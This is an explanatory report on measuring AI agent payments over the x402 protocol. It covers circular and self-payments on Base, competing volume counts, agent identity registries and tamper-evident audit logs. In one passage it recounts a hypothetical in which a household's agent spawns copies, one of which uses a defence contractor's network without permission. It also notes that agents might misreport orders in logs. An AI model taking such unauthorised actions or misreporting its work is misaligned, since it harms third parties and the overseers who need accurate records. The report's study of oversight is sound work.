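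An honest agent can show every one of these signs. The adviser's agent might buy a share price from the same vendor every minute, day and night, for a tenth of a cent each time. If a wallet company manages 300 such agents and funds them all from one account, the ledger shows one funder, 300 wallets and a stream of identical payments to one seller. A fraudster who funded 300 wallets to pay himself would leave the same pattern.

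Where the money goes next can distinguish an honest vendor from a fraudster who funds its own customers. The vendor spends its receipts on staff and servers or pays them to its owners. It has no reason to send them back to whoever funded its customers' wallets, and a facilitator only passes payments forward. The fraudster needs the money back to keep going, and the ledger records that return transfer. Ling and colleagues therefore test whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. The test works for both people and bots because it does not depend on who pays or how often.

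Interpreting payments on a public ledger requires knowing which wallets belong to the same operator. Ling and colleagues link wallets that share a funder, but only if that funder sends money almost exclusively to one operator's wallets. Exchanges fund wallets of all kinds, so two wallets are not linked just because the same exchange funded them. They also link wallets whose addresses share an unusual ending, because someone must have generated that ending on purpose.

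A careful fraudster could still avoid detection by returning the money through an exchange, where it would mix with other customers' deposits. The method is therefore better at proving that payments are circular than at ruling this out.

### Three kinds of settlement

Ling and colleagues call a payment fictitious if the payer and payee are the same address, or if both belong to a closed group that no money leaves. A payment is internal if both sides belong to one linked group but some money leaves the group. All other payments are unattributed.

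| Tier | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves about 27 million times, a fifth of all payments in the study. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November.

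The largest internal group belongs to a service called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and these wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address and none to any outside seller. Of the $415,765 the address received, 98.34% went back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 did not, Ling and colleagues class the whole group as internal rather than fictitious. They do the same for any group in which even a cent does not return to the funder, so the 21.20% figure for fictitious payments is a minimum.

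Ling and colleagues do not say that internal payments, meaning those between one company's wallets, are fake. A company might hold wallets for real customers who pay it by card, and use the ledger to track what each has used. The payments between wallets would then be bookkeeping for real sales. The researchers compare them to a payment processor's internal records, which nobody counts as purchases. National accountants would also leave out these payments and count only the company's sales to customers, which would be in its invoices or card receipts, not on the ledger.

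The grouping could be wrong in places. For up to 12.6% of all payments, a shared funder is the only evidence of a link. If all those payments were between unrelated parties, the fictitious and internal share would fall from 85% to 72%. Leaving the lnpay group out of that share would bring it to 62%. The exact share is uncertain, but most x402 payments on Base very likely stayed among linked wallets.

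### How much could be real trade

Ling and colleagues estimate that genuine trade between independent parties totals between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes every payment they could not prove fictitious, and so all the internal payments. The lower figure includes only unattributed payments to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue, the main one for x402 services. The rest of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments went to addresses outside the catalogue, which could belong to private services or to anyone else.

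Neither figure is a firm limit on sales. Some of the $187,861 may not be trade, because a listed seller could have paid itself from wallets that nobody managed to link. That figure also leaves out sellers who never joined the catalogue. The upper figure is a poor estimate of sales because it counts the same dollar again each time it goes round a group like lnpay's.

The catalogue shows little sign of a busy market. Its 25,163 listings for Base direct payments to only 811 addresses. Of these, 624 had received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. Two addresses account for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them.

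There are real sellers, though. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investment firm that backs companies in this field, describes several. Firecrawl charges one cent to extract the contents of web pages, and StableEnrich sells business contact data to sales teams' agents. Both sell the kind of inputs the adviser's agent buys.

Ling and colleagues tried two ways to learn more about the unattributed payments. In the first, seven people judged whether each of 500 payers looked genuine, and statistical models trained on their answers flagged 88% of unattributed payers as fake-looking. This is weak evidence, because the judges had to rely on the number, size and timing of payments, which can look the same for honest agents and fakes. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the result out of their main figures.

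The second, the time of day, seems more useful. Wallets that pay for catalogue services and belong to no known group have a strong daily rhythm, while wallets in linked groups pay at nearly the same rate around the clock. Real purchases may follow people's working hours even when software makes them. An agent on a fixed schedule would also pay around the clock, so the rhythm cannot show whether a particular wallet's purchases are real.

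The payments also look little like the earlier chain of four firms, in which B and C each buy from one company and sell to another. On Base, sets of wallets each pay one central address, and Ling and colleagues found almost no payments that passed from one address through a second to a third. This suggests that agents on this ledger are not yet buying from agents that buy from other agents. But C might receive money in one wallet and pay D from another, and the two payments would look unrelated.

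### Why payment counts are easy to inflate

Using 39 receipts from June, Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each. A larger sample, spread over the whole period, gave an estimate of $142,996. The facilitators paid these fees, so the payments cost the people making them almost nothing. The lnpay funder got nearly all its money back after 31.6 million payments.

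Some people gain from a high payment count. Public rankings order x402 services by number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens point to heavy use of the protocol. A measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to push it up, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

The facilitators' subsidy also seems to matter. Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging a fee for each settlement on 1 January 2026, and the largest sustained fall in the series began that day. Some large groups of wallets were also shutting down that month, so Ling and colleagues do not claim that the fee caused the whole fall.

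Growth before then came from more payments per wallet, not from new users. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. In December, 46,791 wallets made an average of 920. The October rise began with PING, a token that people could get only by making an x402 payment, so even those early payers were mostly not buying a service.

### Why the other counts differ

Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives about 138.5 million. The TRM Labs count mentioned earlier covers three ledgers. Visa, working with the data company Artemis, left out payments they identified as tests or wash trading. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 days on Base, using data collected on 3 August. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol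 moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers August on five ledgers.

| Count | Ledgers | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis | Base | Mid-2025 to September 2026 | Over 138 million | – |
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
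| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| Bitquery | Five, including Base and Polygon | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Because the first two counts end three months apart, their similar totals don't confirm each other. In June, when Ling and colleagues had already found 136.7 million payments, crypto.news reported Chainalysis's count as just over 100 million. Chainalysis must have used a narrower definition and reached a similar total later.

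Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received more money within 30 days. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are funding regular work, but a script that sends the same money round in circles would produce the same pattern. In one linked group on Base, the receiving address repaid the funder 16 seconds after the funder topped up a wallet.

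TRM Labs went further than most by asking how much of its $52.7 million came from AI agents. It first removed self-payments, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, more than Ling and colleagues' upper figure. One reason may be that TRM did not screen buyers by who funded them. The lnpay group, which has 337 paying wallets, would apparently pass all three of TRM's screens.

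TRM then applied two tests to the remaining money. The looser test counts a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also requires that the payer kept this up for months and either paid more than one seller or appeared in a public registry of agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the registry's entries were mostly placeholders. The agents' share was 0.6% under the stricter test and 7.5% under the looser one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over 16 months.

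By either test, AI agents make less than half of x402 payments. The range depends heavily on the assumption that an agent pays varying prices. If the adviser's agent paid one cent for every share price it looked up, it would fail both tests, and TRM acknowledges that it may be missing such single-purpose agents. Varying prices are also weak evidence that the payer is an agent. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices.

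The busy wallet could also have made about 40% of the payments in Jin and colleagues' census, if it paid at a steady rate from mid-July, when it started. Jin and colleagues found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, and describe a market of repeated, small exchanges of services. They confirmed that each payment took place but did not look for linked wallets. Most sellers were also barely active. Of the 80,642 sellers that Bitquery counted on Base in July, 79,301 took fewer than ten payments, and under 5% of those took any in August.

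Bitquery's dollar total is high because it includes every transfer by signed authorisation. A single contract that moves USDC between ledgers accounts for 88% of the money. On Base alone, Bitquery counted 9.7 million payments in August, worth $35.9 million. That is fewer payments than Jin and colleagues found in their 30 days, but 56 times the value.

The two most detailed studies disagree about how concentrated payments are on Solana. Ling and colleagues found that one address received 64.5% of x402 payments there. Bitquery sampled one day in August, after that study had ended, and found no seller with more than 5.4%. It calls Solana the one ledger that behaves like a market. But Solana does not mark signed authorisations as Base does, so Bitquery counted all payments of a cent or less for which someone other than the payer covered the network fee. Bitquery acknowledges that these could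 include spam.

### Did volume fall by 93%?

*Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that x402 volume had fallen 93% in 2026. "Volume" can mean the number of payments or their value, and the two have moved differently.

The number did fall by about that much at first. BeInCrypto cites Artemis data in which daily payments fell 92%, from 731,000 in December 2025 to 57,000 in February 2026. In Ling and colleagues' figures, which cover a longer period, payments on Base fell 93%, from an average of 2.1 million a day in November to 145,500 a day from January to June.

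The number of payments then recovered. By Cryptopolitan's figures, payments on four ledgers in the week of 17 August totalled about $367,950 and averaged just under 4 cents, which implies more than 9 million payments. Their total value was 96% below that of the record week in November 2025, which was just over $10 million. Other Artemis figures, in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, show a smaller drop, with monthly value falling 77% between November and May.

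A fall of 93% is therefore believable for the value of payments since late 2025, or for their number up to the spring, but it is wrong for their number up to September. The fall is also weak evidence of a change in demand. Much of it happened because the three wallets that paid themselves, which made about 42% of November's payments on Base, were switched off. The August recovery is also weak evidence of growth, since the wallet that made 13.2 million payments to one address was active that week.

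### From transfers to production

To measure production, a statistician has to know that one unit made something and another unit bought it. The ledger shows only that money moved. A payment from a wallet to itself involves no second unit. A transfer through a bridge moves the owner's money without buying anything except perhaps the bridge's service. Two wallets that pay each other might belong to one company or to two companies billing each other, and the payments add to gross output only in the second case.

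The ledger also leaves out anything a seller bills monthly, such as the adviser's processor time. TRM Labs notes that some sellers let a buyer settle several purchases with one payment, so even an accurate count of payments can understate the number of purchases.

Data companies' labels can hide these problems. Dune, a platform for ledger data, classifies all the agent payments in its dataset as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. A statistician who relied on that label would record the three wallets' payments to themselves as intermediate consumption.

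The ledger could still help a statistical agency decide whom to ask. After Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets, three operators accounted for more than half of all payments on Base. An agency with the power to require answers could ask each operator what it had sold, to whom and for how much, to learn whether the internal payments reflected sales to real customers. It could question only operators in its own country, and most of the unattributed money went to addresses whose owners nobody has named.

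An overseer may get more from the ledger than a statistician, because the details that distort the totals can help an investigation. The three wallets that paid themselves got their first money from two exchanges, Binance and Gate. If those exchanges checked their customers' identities, a court or regulator could ask them who opened the accounts. The adviser's agent is harder to trace if its wallet company tops up hundreds of agents from one account, because the ledger's trail then ends at the wallet company.

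## Identifying agents and those who answer for them

An investigator might get past the wallet company if the adviser's agent attached an agent identifier to each payment. This is a mark that lets others tell which agent, or whose agent, they are dealing with. It could name any of four things:

- the software, meaning the AI model and the program around it, which thousands of customers may share
- the running copy, meaning one session of that software working for one user
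- the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent
- the principal, for whom the agent acts.

If the adviser runs the agent on its own computers, the adviser is both operator and principal. If it rents the agent from an AI company, that company is the operator. Software cannot owe tax or answer to a court, but operators and principals can. Gong argues that an agent's identity should link several of these with what its wallet may spend and evidence of its past behaviour.

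### Four hard cases

Suppose the adviser's agent starts a helper that buys one share price and shuts down 20 milliseconds later. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, say that an identification system should cover agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that exist for 20 years. No person could register the helper in time, so software would have to issue its identifier. If someone later disputes the purchase, there is no helper left to examine or switch off, and its identifier is useful only if the buyer or seller kept it with the record of the sale. The adviser, who is the principal, still exists, so an identifier for the adviser works as well as it would if the agent were long-lived.

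The agent might also make a thousand copies of itself to study a thousand companies. The copies would all share a software name with many other customers' agents. That name would help someone find every agent running a faulty version, much as a model number helps with a product recall, but it would not identify a buyer. If an attacker hijacked one copy, an investigator would need an identifier for that copy to separate its purchases from those of the other 999. A statistician wouldn't need to tell the copies apart, but would need to know that all their purchases belong to the adviser to avoid counting one firm a thousand times.

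An agent may hire another that acts for a different principal. If the adviser's agent pays a research firm's agent to value a company, the second agent acts for the research firm. Identifiers for both principals would show who bought from whom, but not that the data the firm's agent then bought were for the adviser's task. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest linking each new copy's identifier to that of the agent that created it, but this would not cover hired agents that already existed.

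In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks its agent to speed up its internet. The agent starts 17 copies, which work with other companies' agents, and one of the AIs uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

Ownership can also change while an agent keeps running. If a developer sells a weather-forecasting agent to a larger company, the software and the running copy may stay the same, but the principal, the taxpayer and perhaps the industry code change. Without a dated history of owners, a tax office could pursue the new owner for tax on the old owner's sales. Customers might also trust the agent because of reviews the old owner earned.

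### Agent cards and links to people

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed that an agent's requests carry an identifier, for example in the header, the part of a web request that describes the sender. The identifier could come with an agent card, which might describe the software and its test results, the goals and permissions of the particular copy running, and the people and companies involved. In one of the paper's examples, members of the public report an agent for financial scams. A regulator finds the identifier in the agent's transactions, looks up the card and asks the deployer, the company that runs the agent as a service, to investigate the agent or shut it down.

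Deployers could attach these identifiers because they already see what their agents send and receive. But someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer has no deployer. Cloud companies could oversee agents that need a lot of rented computing power, but those that need little would be easy to miss.

An identifier is also easy to copy unless it comes with proof. An attacker could change it on the way to the seller, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, encrypted connections would prevent tampering, and digital signatures would prevent forgery. To stop attackers from reusing a genuine identifier, deployers would have to bind it to the agent's output, perhaps by adapting the standards that record where a digital image came from.

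In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the link to a person as a separate piece of infrastructure, which they call identity binding. Someone checks the identity of a person or company and then connects it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and reveal it under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

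If a card gave only a name, a statistician would have to match it to a business register, as ONS does with the names on bank accounts. Including the business's registration number would avoid that work.

### Pseudonyms with a person behind them

The workshop design that Hadfield and colleagues describe keeps the principal's name out of ordinary transactions:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal and gives it a pseudonym.
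2. When the agent buys share prices, the data vendor can ignore the pseudonym, check with the registry that it is genuine, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as what the agent may do and who authorised it.
3. If the agent causes harm, a neutral party that holds the sensitive data reveals the principal through a legal process.

The pseudonyms are "pairwise", which usually means that a person or agent has a different one for each organisation it deals with. If so, the data vendor and the cloud company could not combine their records about the adviser, and a statistician could not add up the adviser's purchases across sellers without the registry's help. A registry that matched its principals to a business register could turn sellers' records into totals by industry without naming anyone.

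China has built a national system on similar lines. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by people who helped to build the system, describes it before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system divides information about a person between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security can match a reference number to a person but does not know which agents that person has, while the State Information Center can match the same number to the agents but does not know who the person is.

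In each purchase, an agent can prove to the seller that it has a verified principal without revealing who the principal is. To trace the agent, a legal authority must get the reference number from the State Information Center and then ask the ministry whose number it is. For companies, the national register of organisations takes the ministry's place, so a trace would lead to the kind of record that statisticians use.

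The Chinese system is less able to tell copies of an agent apart. Helpers that share their parent's connection to the system also share its signing key, so a signature cannot show which of them acted. Registration is voluntary. Cao (2026) reported in June, in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, that separate national standards also cover identity codes for agents.

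### A registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on Ethereum, a public ledger, and on compatible ledgers such as Base. Anyone can register an agent without an identity check. Ethereum's specification describes an identity registry, which gives each agent a number and points to a file describing it; a reputation registry, which collects customers' ratings; and a validation registry, which records independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's number is a token that its owner can sell, so the ledger dates every change of owner but identifies owners only by address.

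Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three ledgers from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
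| Rated agents with no ratings left once those of flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents (7%) had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may not work. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of all the identities, and more than half of the identities there never pointed to a file. Across the three ledgers, 98,702 agents had usable descriptions, but these contained only 14,530 different texts.

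The first owner of an identity may be neither the agent's operator nor its principal. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses. The number of registrations is therefore a poor guide to how many agents exist or how many firms use them.

The ratings are even less reliable. The registry bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but an owner can get around this by using a new wallet. Reviewers do not have to show that they bought anything. On each ledger, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any USDC payment of the kind that x402 uses.

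Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their wallets had received their first money from the same source. As with x402 payments, a shared funder does not prove a link, so the flagged shares may be too high. They also found almost no evidence that reviewers were customers, and that finding does not depend on the flags.

A single dishonest reviewer can also move an agent's average score almost anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of this size moves the average to t:

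new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The registry accepts such numbers because reviewers can also use the field for measures such as revenue and response times. Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 would block this attack, but four more ratings of 100 would still raise the average of an agent with four ratings from 80 to 90. A rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent in fees. Among agents there whose payments the researchers could attribute, the median agent had received 70 cents through x402.

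Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average and tying each rating to a payment or a completed task. The median would help, but proof of payment may add little on a ledger where people can pay themselves almost for free. A dishonest seller could send a cent between two of its own wallets and attach the receipt to a five-star review. The validation registry might supply better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues did not find one operating on any of the three ledgers.

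### Vouching for agents at checkout

Card networks and credit bureaus already know many consumers, so they can vouch for an agent by vouching for the person behind it. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* describes Agent Trust, which the credit bureau Experian launched in April 2026. Experian links a verified consumer to an agent, issues a token for each transaction and scores the agent on its behaviour. Network companies such as Cloudflare can check the token before a request reaches a merchant's website. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify agents. A narrower scheme, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures to show who sent a request and leaves others to judge whether to trust the sender.

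Merchants want these schemes because they struggle to tell a customer's shopping agent from a program that copies their prices. theCUBE Research finds that the schemes can show what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, but that nothing similar exists for businesses. The schemes could therefore help a statistician recognise household purchases, but would do little to help classify the investment adviser's purchases. Even a purchase by a verified household might be an input to a side business.

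### Registration by law

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed plan for the kind of registration requirement that Hadfield and Koh considered. Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each AI system to at least one legal person. AI systems would have to register to take part in the economy. Each registered system would also carry legal terms that software can read, and other software would check its actions against them. They are promoting their own architecture, and they list testing it in practice as an open question.

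Arbel and colleagues want the law to create "A-corps", companies that AIs run and people own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. It would act through a digital certificate, and the law would not treat an action without one as the company's. They argue that tracing actions to people is not enough, because agents will make many decisions that nobody reviews. They think an A-corp with assets to lose would have a reason to keep its agents within the law.

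A statistician could easily find an A-corp listed on the company register. In August, Hadfield and colleagues reported that Argentina's Congress was considering a bill along these lines and that Delaware had introduced a similar proposal. They also warned that people could use such companies to escape liability.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) would encourage registration rather than require it. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and an agreed way to settle disputes. Limited liability could attract many operators, but people harmed by an agent might recover less unless the bond was large enough.

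### What finance learned about identifying companies

Finance already has a worldwide identifier for principals. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators and trading partners struggled to add up what its many companies owed, partly because their databases had no common way to identify each one. Governments responded with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. The code leads to a free public record of the organisation's legal name, address and, usually, national business register number. Many records also name parent companies. If the adviser's agent attached an LEI to its payments, a statistician could find the adviser's industry without guessing from a name.

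Most LEI holders are organisations that trade in financial markets, where regulators often require the code. Issuers have assigned a few million codes, but the UK alone has more than five million organisations, judging by ONS's figures. Holders must pay to renew their codes each year, and the issuer rechecks their details when they do. A large share of codes have lapsed, often because a firm that needed one for a particular trade had no reason to keep paying. A lapsed code still identifies the right company, but the recorded address or parent may be out of date.

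An agent registry would probably have the same problem with renewals, and yearly renewal makes no sense for a helper that exists for 20 milliseconds. It would be simpler to give the lasting code to the principal and let the principal's software issue short-lived identifiers under it.

| Scheme | Who issues the identifier | Who checks it | What a seller learns | Link to a business register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
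| Agent card | Deployer | Seller, bank or another agent | Whatever the card includes | If the card gives a registration number |
| Workshop pseudonym | Third-party registry | Seller, if it chooses | That a principal exists, or more with permission | Only through the registry |
| China's national system | State Information Center | Seller's software | That a verified principal exists | Yes for companies, through a legal trace |
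| ERC-8004 | Public registry, automatically | Anyone | The agent's file and its owner's address | No |
| Experian Agent Trust | Experian | Network companies and merchants | That a verified consumer stands behind the agent | No, since it covers consumers |
| Mandatory legal registry | Independent registry | Organisations that deal with the agent | Depends on the law | Likely, if it records registration numbers |
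| LEI | Accredited issuers | Anyone | Legal name and address | Usually direct |

### Loss of privacy

If agents do much of a person's buying and correspondence, a record of the agents' actions is close to a record of the person's life. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that identifiers could help attackers pick out valuable targets.

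Pseudonyms solve part of the problem, since a data vendor that never learns the adviser's name cannot leak it. But a vendor that sees the same pseudonym every day can still build a profile. In China's system, the State Information Center can tell which agents belong to the same unnamed person, and a state that can compel both agencies can learn the name. He and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such a system suits people who have more to fear from companies than from the state. They also argue that no country should use it for agents unless its courts can restrain the authorities, but they do not say whether China's courts can.

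Statisticians could manage with much less information. The Spanish adviser's agent could present a signed statement that its principal is a financial firm resident in Spain, without naming it. Techniques for revealing only selected facts already exist. With this statement, a seller could report its sales by the buyer's industry and country. A tax office, however, could not use the statement to find the adviser.

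### Power over who can trade

Whoever runs a widely used registry can stop an agent from trading by removing it or lowering its score. theCUBE Research compares Experian's scheme to a credit bureau that has no law to restrain it. The agent's owner cannot inspect the scoring model and has no clear way to appeal. It suggests signed credentials that sellers can check without contacting the registry, and a public log of every downgrade. (It is promoting a log of its own.)

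A seller that checks an agent's credential without contacting the registry may not find out that the registry cancelled it an hour ago. When sellers check the agent's status with the registry at every purchase, as China's system allows, a cancellation takes effect at the agent's next purchase. That stops a fraudulent agent sooner, but a mistaken cancellation can also shut out an honest firm before anyone has looked at the case. A registry with that power needs a fast appeals process.

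### Operators who stay out

Dishonest operators have little reason to join a voluntary registry, though honest sellers could press them to join by restricting agents that stay out. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on IDs, suggest that payment services could limit how often agents without identifiers can make requests, while still serving them. They point out that HTTPS, the standard for secure web connections, became normal without central enforcement, in part because browsers and search engines favoured it. Such pressure works only when the other party to a sale is honest, and the three wallets on Base that paid themselves had no separate seller who could refuse them.

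Fraudsters can also join under someone else's name. He and colleagues discuss "straw principals", real people who agree to stand in for those responsible. China's system makes this easier because it checks a person's identity only once, however many agents that person adds later.

A careless registry could help dishonest operators look respectable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites without one. TRUSTe often had not made the checks it claimed to make.

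Compulsory registration would let an overseer act against an unregistered agent without first proving fraud. The requirement would apply only in countries that adopted it. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on agents' access to payments could push them towards less regulated systems.

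## Audit trails: showing what was bought and on whose authority

An investigator can use an identifier to find the investment adviser, but it does not show what the adviser told its agent to buy. The investigator needs an audit trail for that, a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what an agent did, for whom and on what authority.

A bank entry shows that $50 left an account, but not whether the agent had permission to spend it. A developer's debugging log may contain far more, including every request and error message, but developers keep it to find faults and can edit it, change its format or delete it after a week. These logs typically record that a payment went through without linking it to anyone's approval, according to *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026).

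### What an outsider has to reconstruct

Suppose the adviser's agent pays one cent to look up a share price, and a regulator later asks whether the agent was allowed to make that purchase. The regulator needs six pieces of evidence, and no single party can easily supply all of them.

| Evidence | What it should show | Who can best record it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the adviser asked for | The adviser's software |
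| Authority | What the agent could spend, on what and until when | The adviser or its wallet company |
| Offer | The seller's product, price and terms | The data vendor |
| Acceptance | Which offer the agent took, and when | Both sides |
| Payment | How much moved, from whom to whom | The bank or public ledger |
| Delivery | What arrived, and whether it matched the offer | Both sides |

A public ledger records only the payment in an x402 purchase, so the offer and the acceptance are lost unless one of the companies saves them. Without records of the offer and the delivery, nobody could tell that some agents in the benchmark had paid twice for the same data.

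Authority is hard to record because it changes. The adviser might set a limit of $5 on Monday and raise it to $50 on Wednesday. A $20 purchase on Thursday would be within the limit, but a regulator who saw only Monday's setting would think it was over. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose a separate record for every change in an agent's permissions. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, would also record which model and which version of the firm's policy were active at the time.

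### How a log can reveal tampering

The firm that keeps a log may have the most to gain from changing it. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect a change, though it cannot prevent one. *The Agent Record* (2026), a technical proposal for such logs, adapts a method that already helps expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. A common function, SHA-256, produces hashes of 64 characters, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The example below uses two-digit hashes, which are too short to be secure but easy to check by hand.

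| Entry | What it records | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adviser's instruction, with a $5 limit | 14 |
| 2 | The agent's order for one share price | 52 |
| 3 | A payment of one cent | 37 |
| 4 | Delivery of the share price | 81 |

To combine two hashes, triple the first, add the second and keep the last two digits.

1. The agent's software submits each entry. The log's operator hashes it and returns a signed receipt.
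2. By 10:00 the log has two entries. The operator combines 14 and 52 to get 94, and signs that number along with the time and the number of entries.
3. By 10:05 it has four. The operator combines 37 and 81 to get 92, then combines 94 and 92 to get 74, and signs 74 as the new summary.
4. A regulator wants to know whether the payment is in the log. The operator shows it entry 3 and the numbers 81 and 94. The regulator hashes the entry, repeats the arithmetic and gets 74. This is an inclusion proof.
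5. An auditor who saved the 10:00 summary wants to know whether anyone has changed the older entries. The operator supplies 92, and the auditor combines it with 94 and also gets 74. This is a consistency proof.

If the adviser later raises the limit in entry 1 to $50, the entry's hash might change from 14 to 29. The summary would then be 09, which does not match the signed 74.

In step 4, the regulator never saw the other three entries. The same method works for long logs, because each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of entries it can cover. If the adviser's agent makes 20,000 purchases a year and each takes four entries, proving that one entry is in the log takes only 17 hashes.

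An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the auditor. *The Agent Record* therefore relies on independent "witnesses", who check each summary against the last one they saw, sign it and publish it where the operator cannot alter it. The registry that uses the design signs a summary every five minutes, so if the witnesses are honest, it could not backdate an entry by much more than five minutes.

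The software that checks the proofs can also be wrong. Reviewers found that the proposal's checking program sometimes tested a signature with a key that came in the same file, so a forger could supply both. An arithmetic error also made the program accept forged proofs for logs of more than about 4.3 billion entries. The developers fixed these faults, but by August 2026 nobody outside the project had built a working checker from the written description.

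### What the arithmetic cannot prove

Matching hashes show that nobody changed an entry after the operator signed the summary, but not that the entry was true. If the vendor sent an error page and the agent's software recorded "share price delivered", the hashes for that false entry would still match.

They also don't show that the log is complete. A receipt can expose an operator that accepts an entry and then drops it, but a purchase that the agent never reported has no receipt. Comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps offers the best chance of finding it. If a public ledger shows 20,000 payments from the agent's wallet and the log has 19,990, ten are missing. Payment records are useful for this check because the adviser cannot edit them.

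### Who should write the record

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest activity logs, which record selected inputs and outputs of an agent. The company that runs the agent as a service could keep a log, and so could each seller. A seller sees only its own part of the agent's work, but may see better what the purchase led to. Chan and colleagues do not specify how much detail to record or set a common format.

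Several people have proposed formats in Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The documents discussed here, including *The Agent Record*, are not standards. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) records that in July 2026 the IETF declined a request for a session on starting a working group in this area.

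The drafts differ on whom to trust to keep the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want every participant to record its own part. The user's software would record instructions and approvals, the agent would record its actions and anything it delegated, and the seller would record the request as it arrived. If the agent misreported an order, the seller's record could contradict the agent's. For consequential actions, Kühlewind and Birkholz also want a separate service to store the records and enter them in a tamper-evident log.

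*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the platform that issues an agent's identity sign the log entries instead of the agent. An agent without the platform's signing key could not forge its own history, even if someone hijacked it. But Hood accepts that a compromised platform could register a false agent, refuse valid entries, backdate others or show different logs to different people. The draft leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

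Hood's log would also be of limited use for studying purchases. The five events it must accept concern an agent's identity, such as its creation, suspension and retirement. A regulator could learn that an agent was suspended on the day of a purchase, but not what the agent bought.

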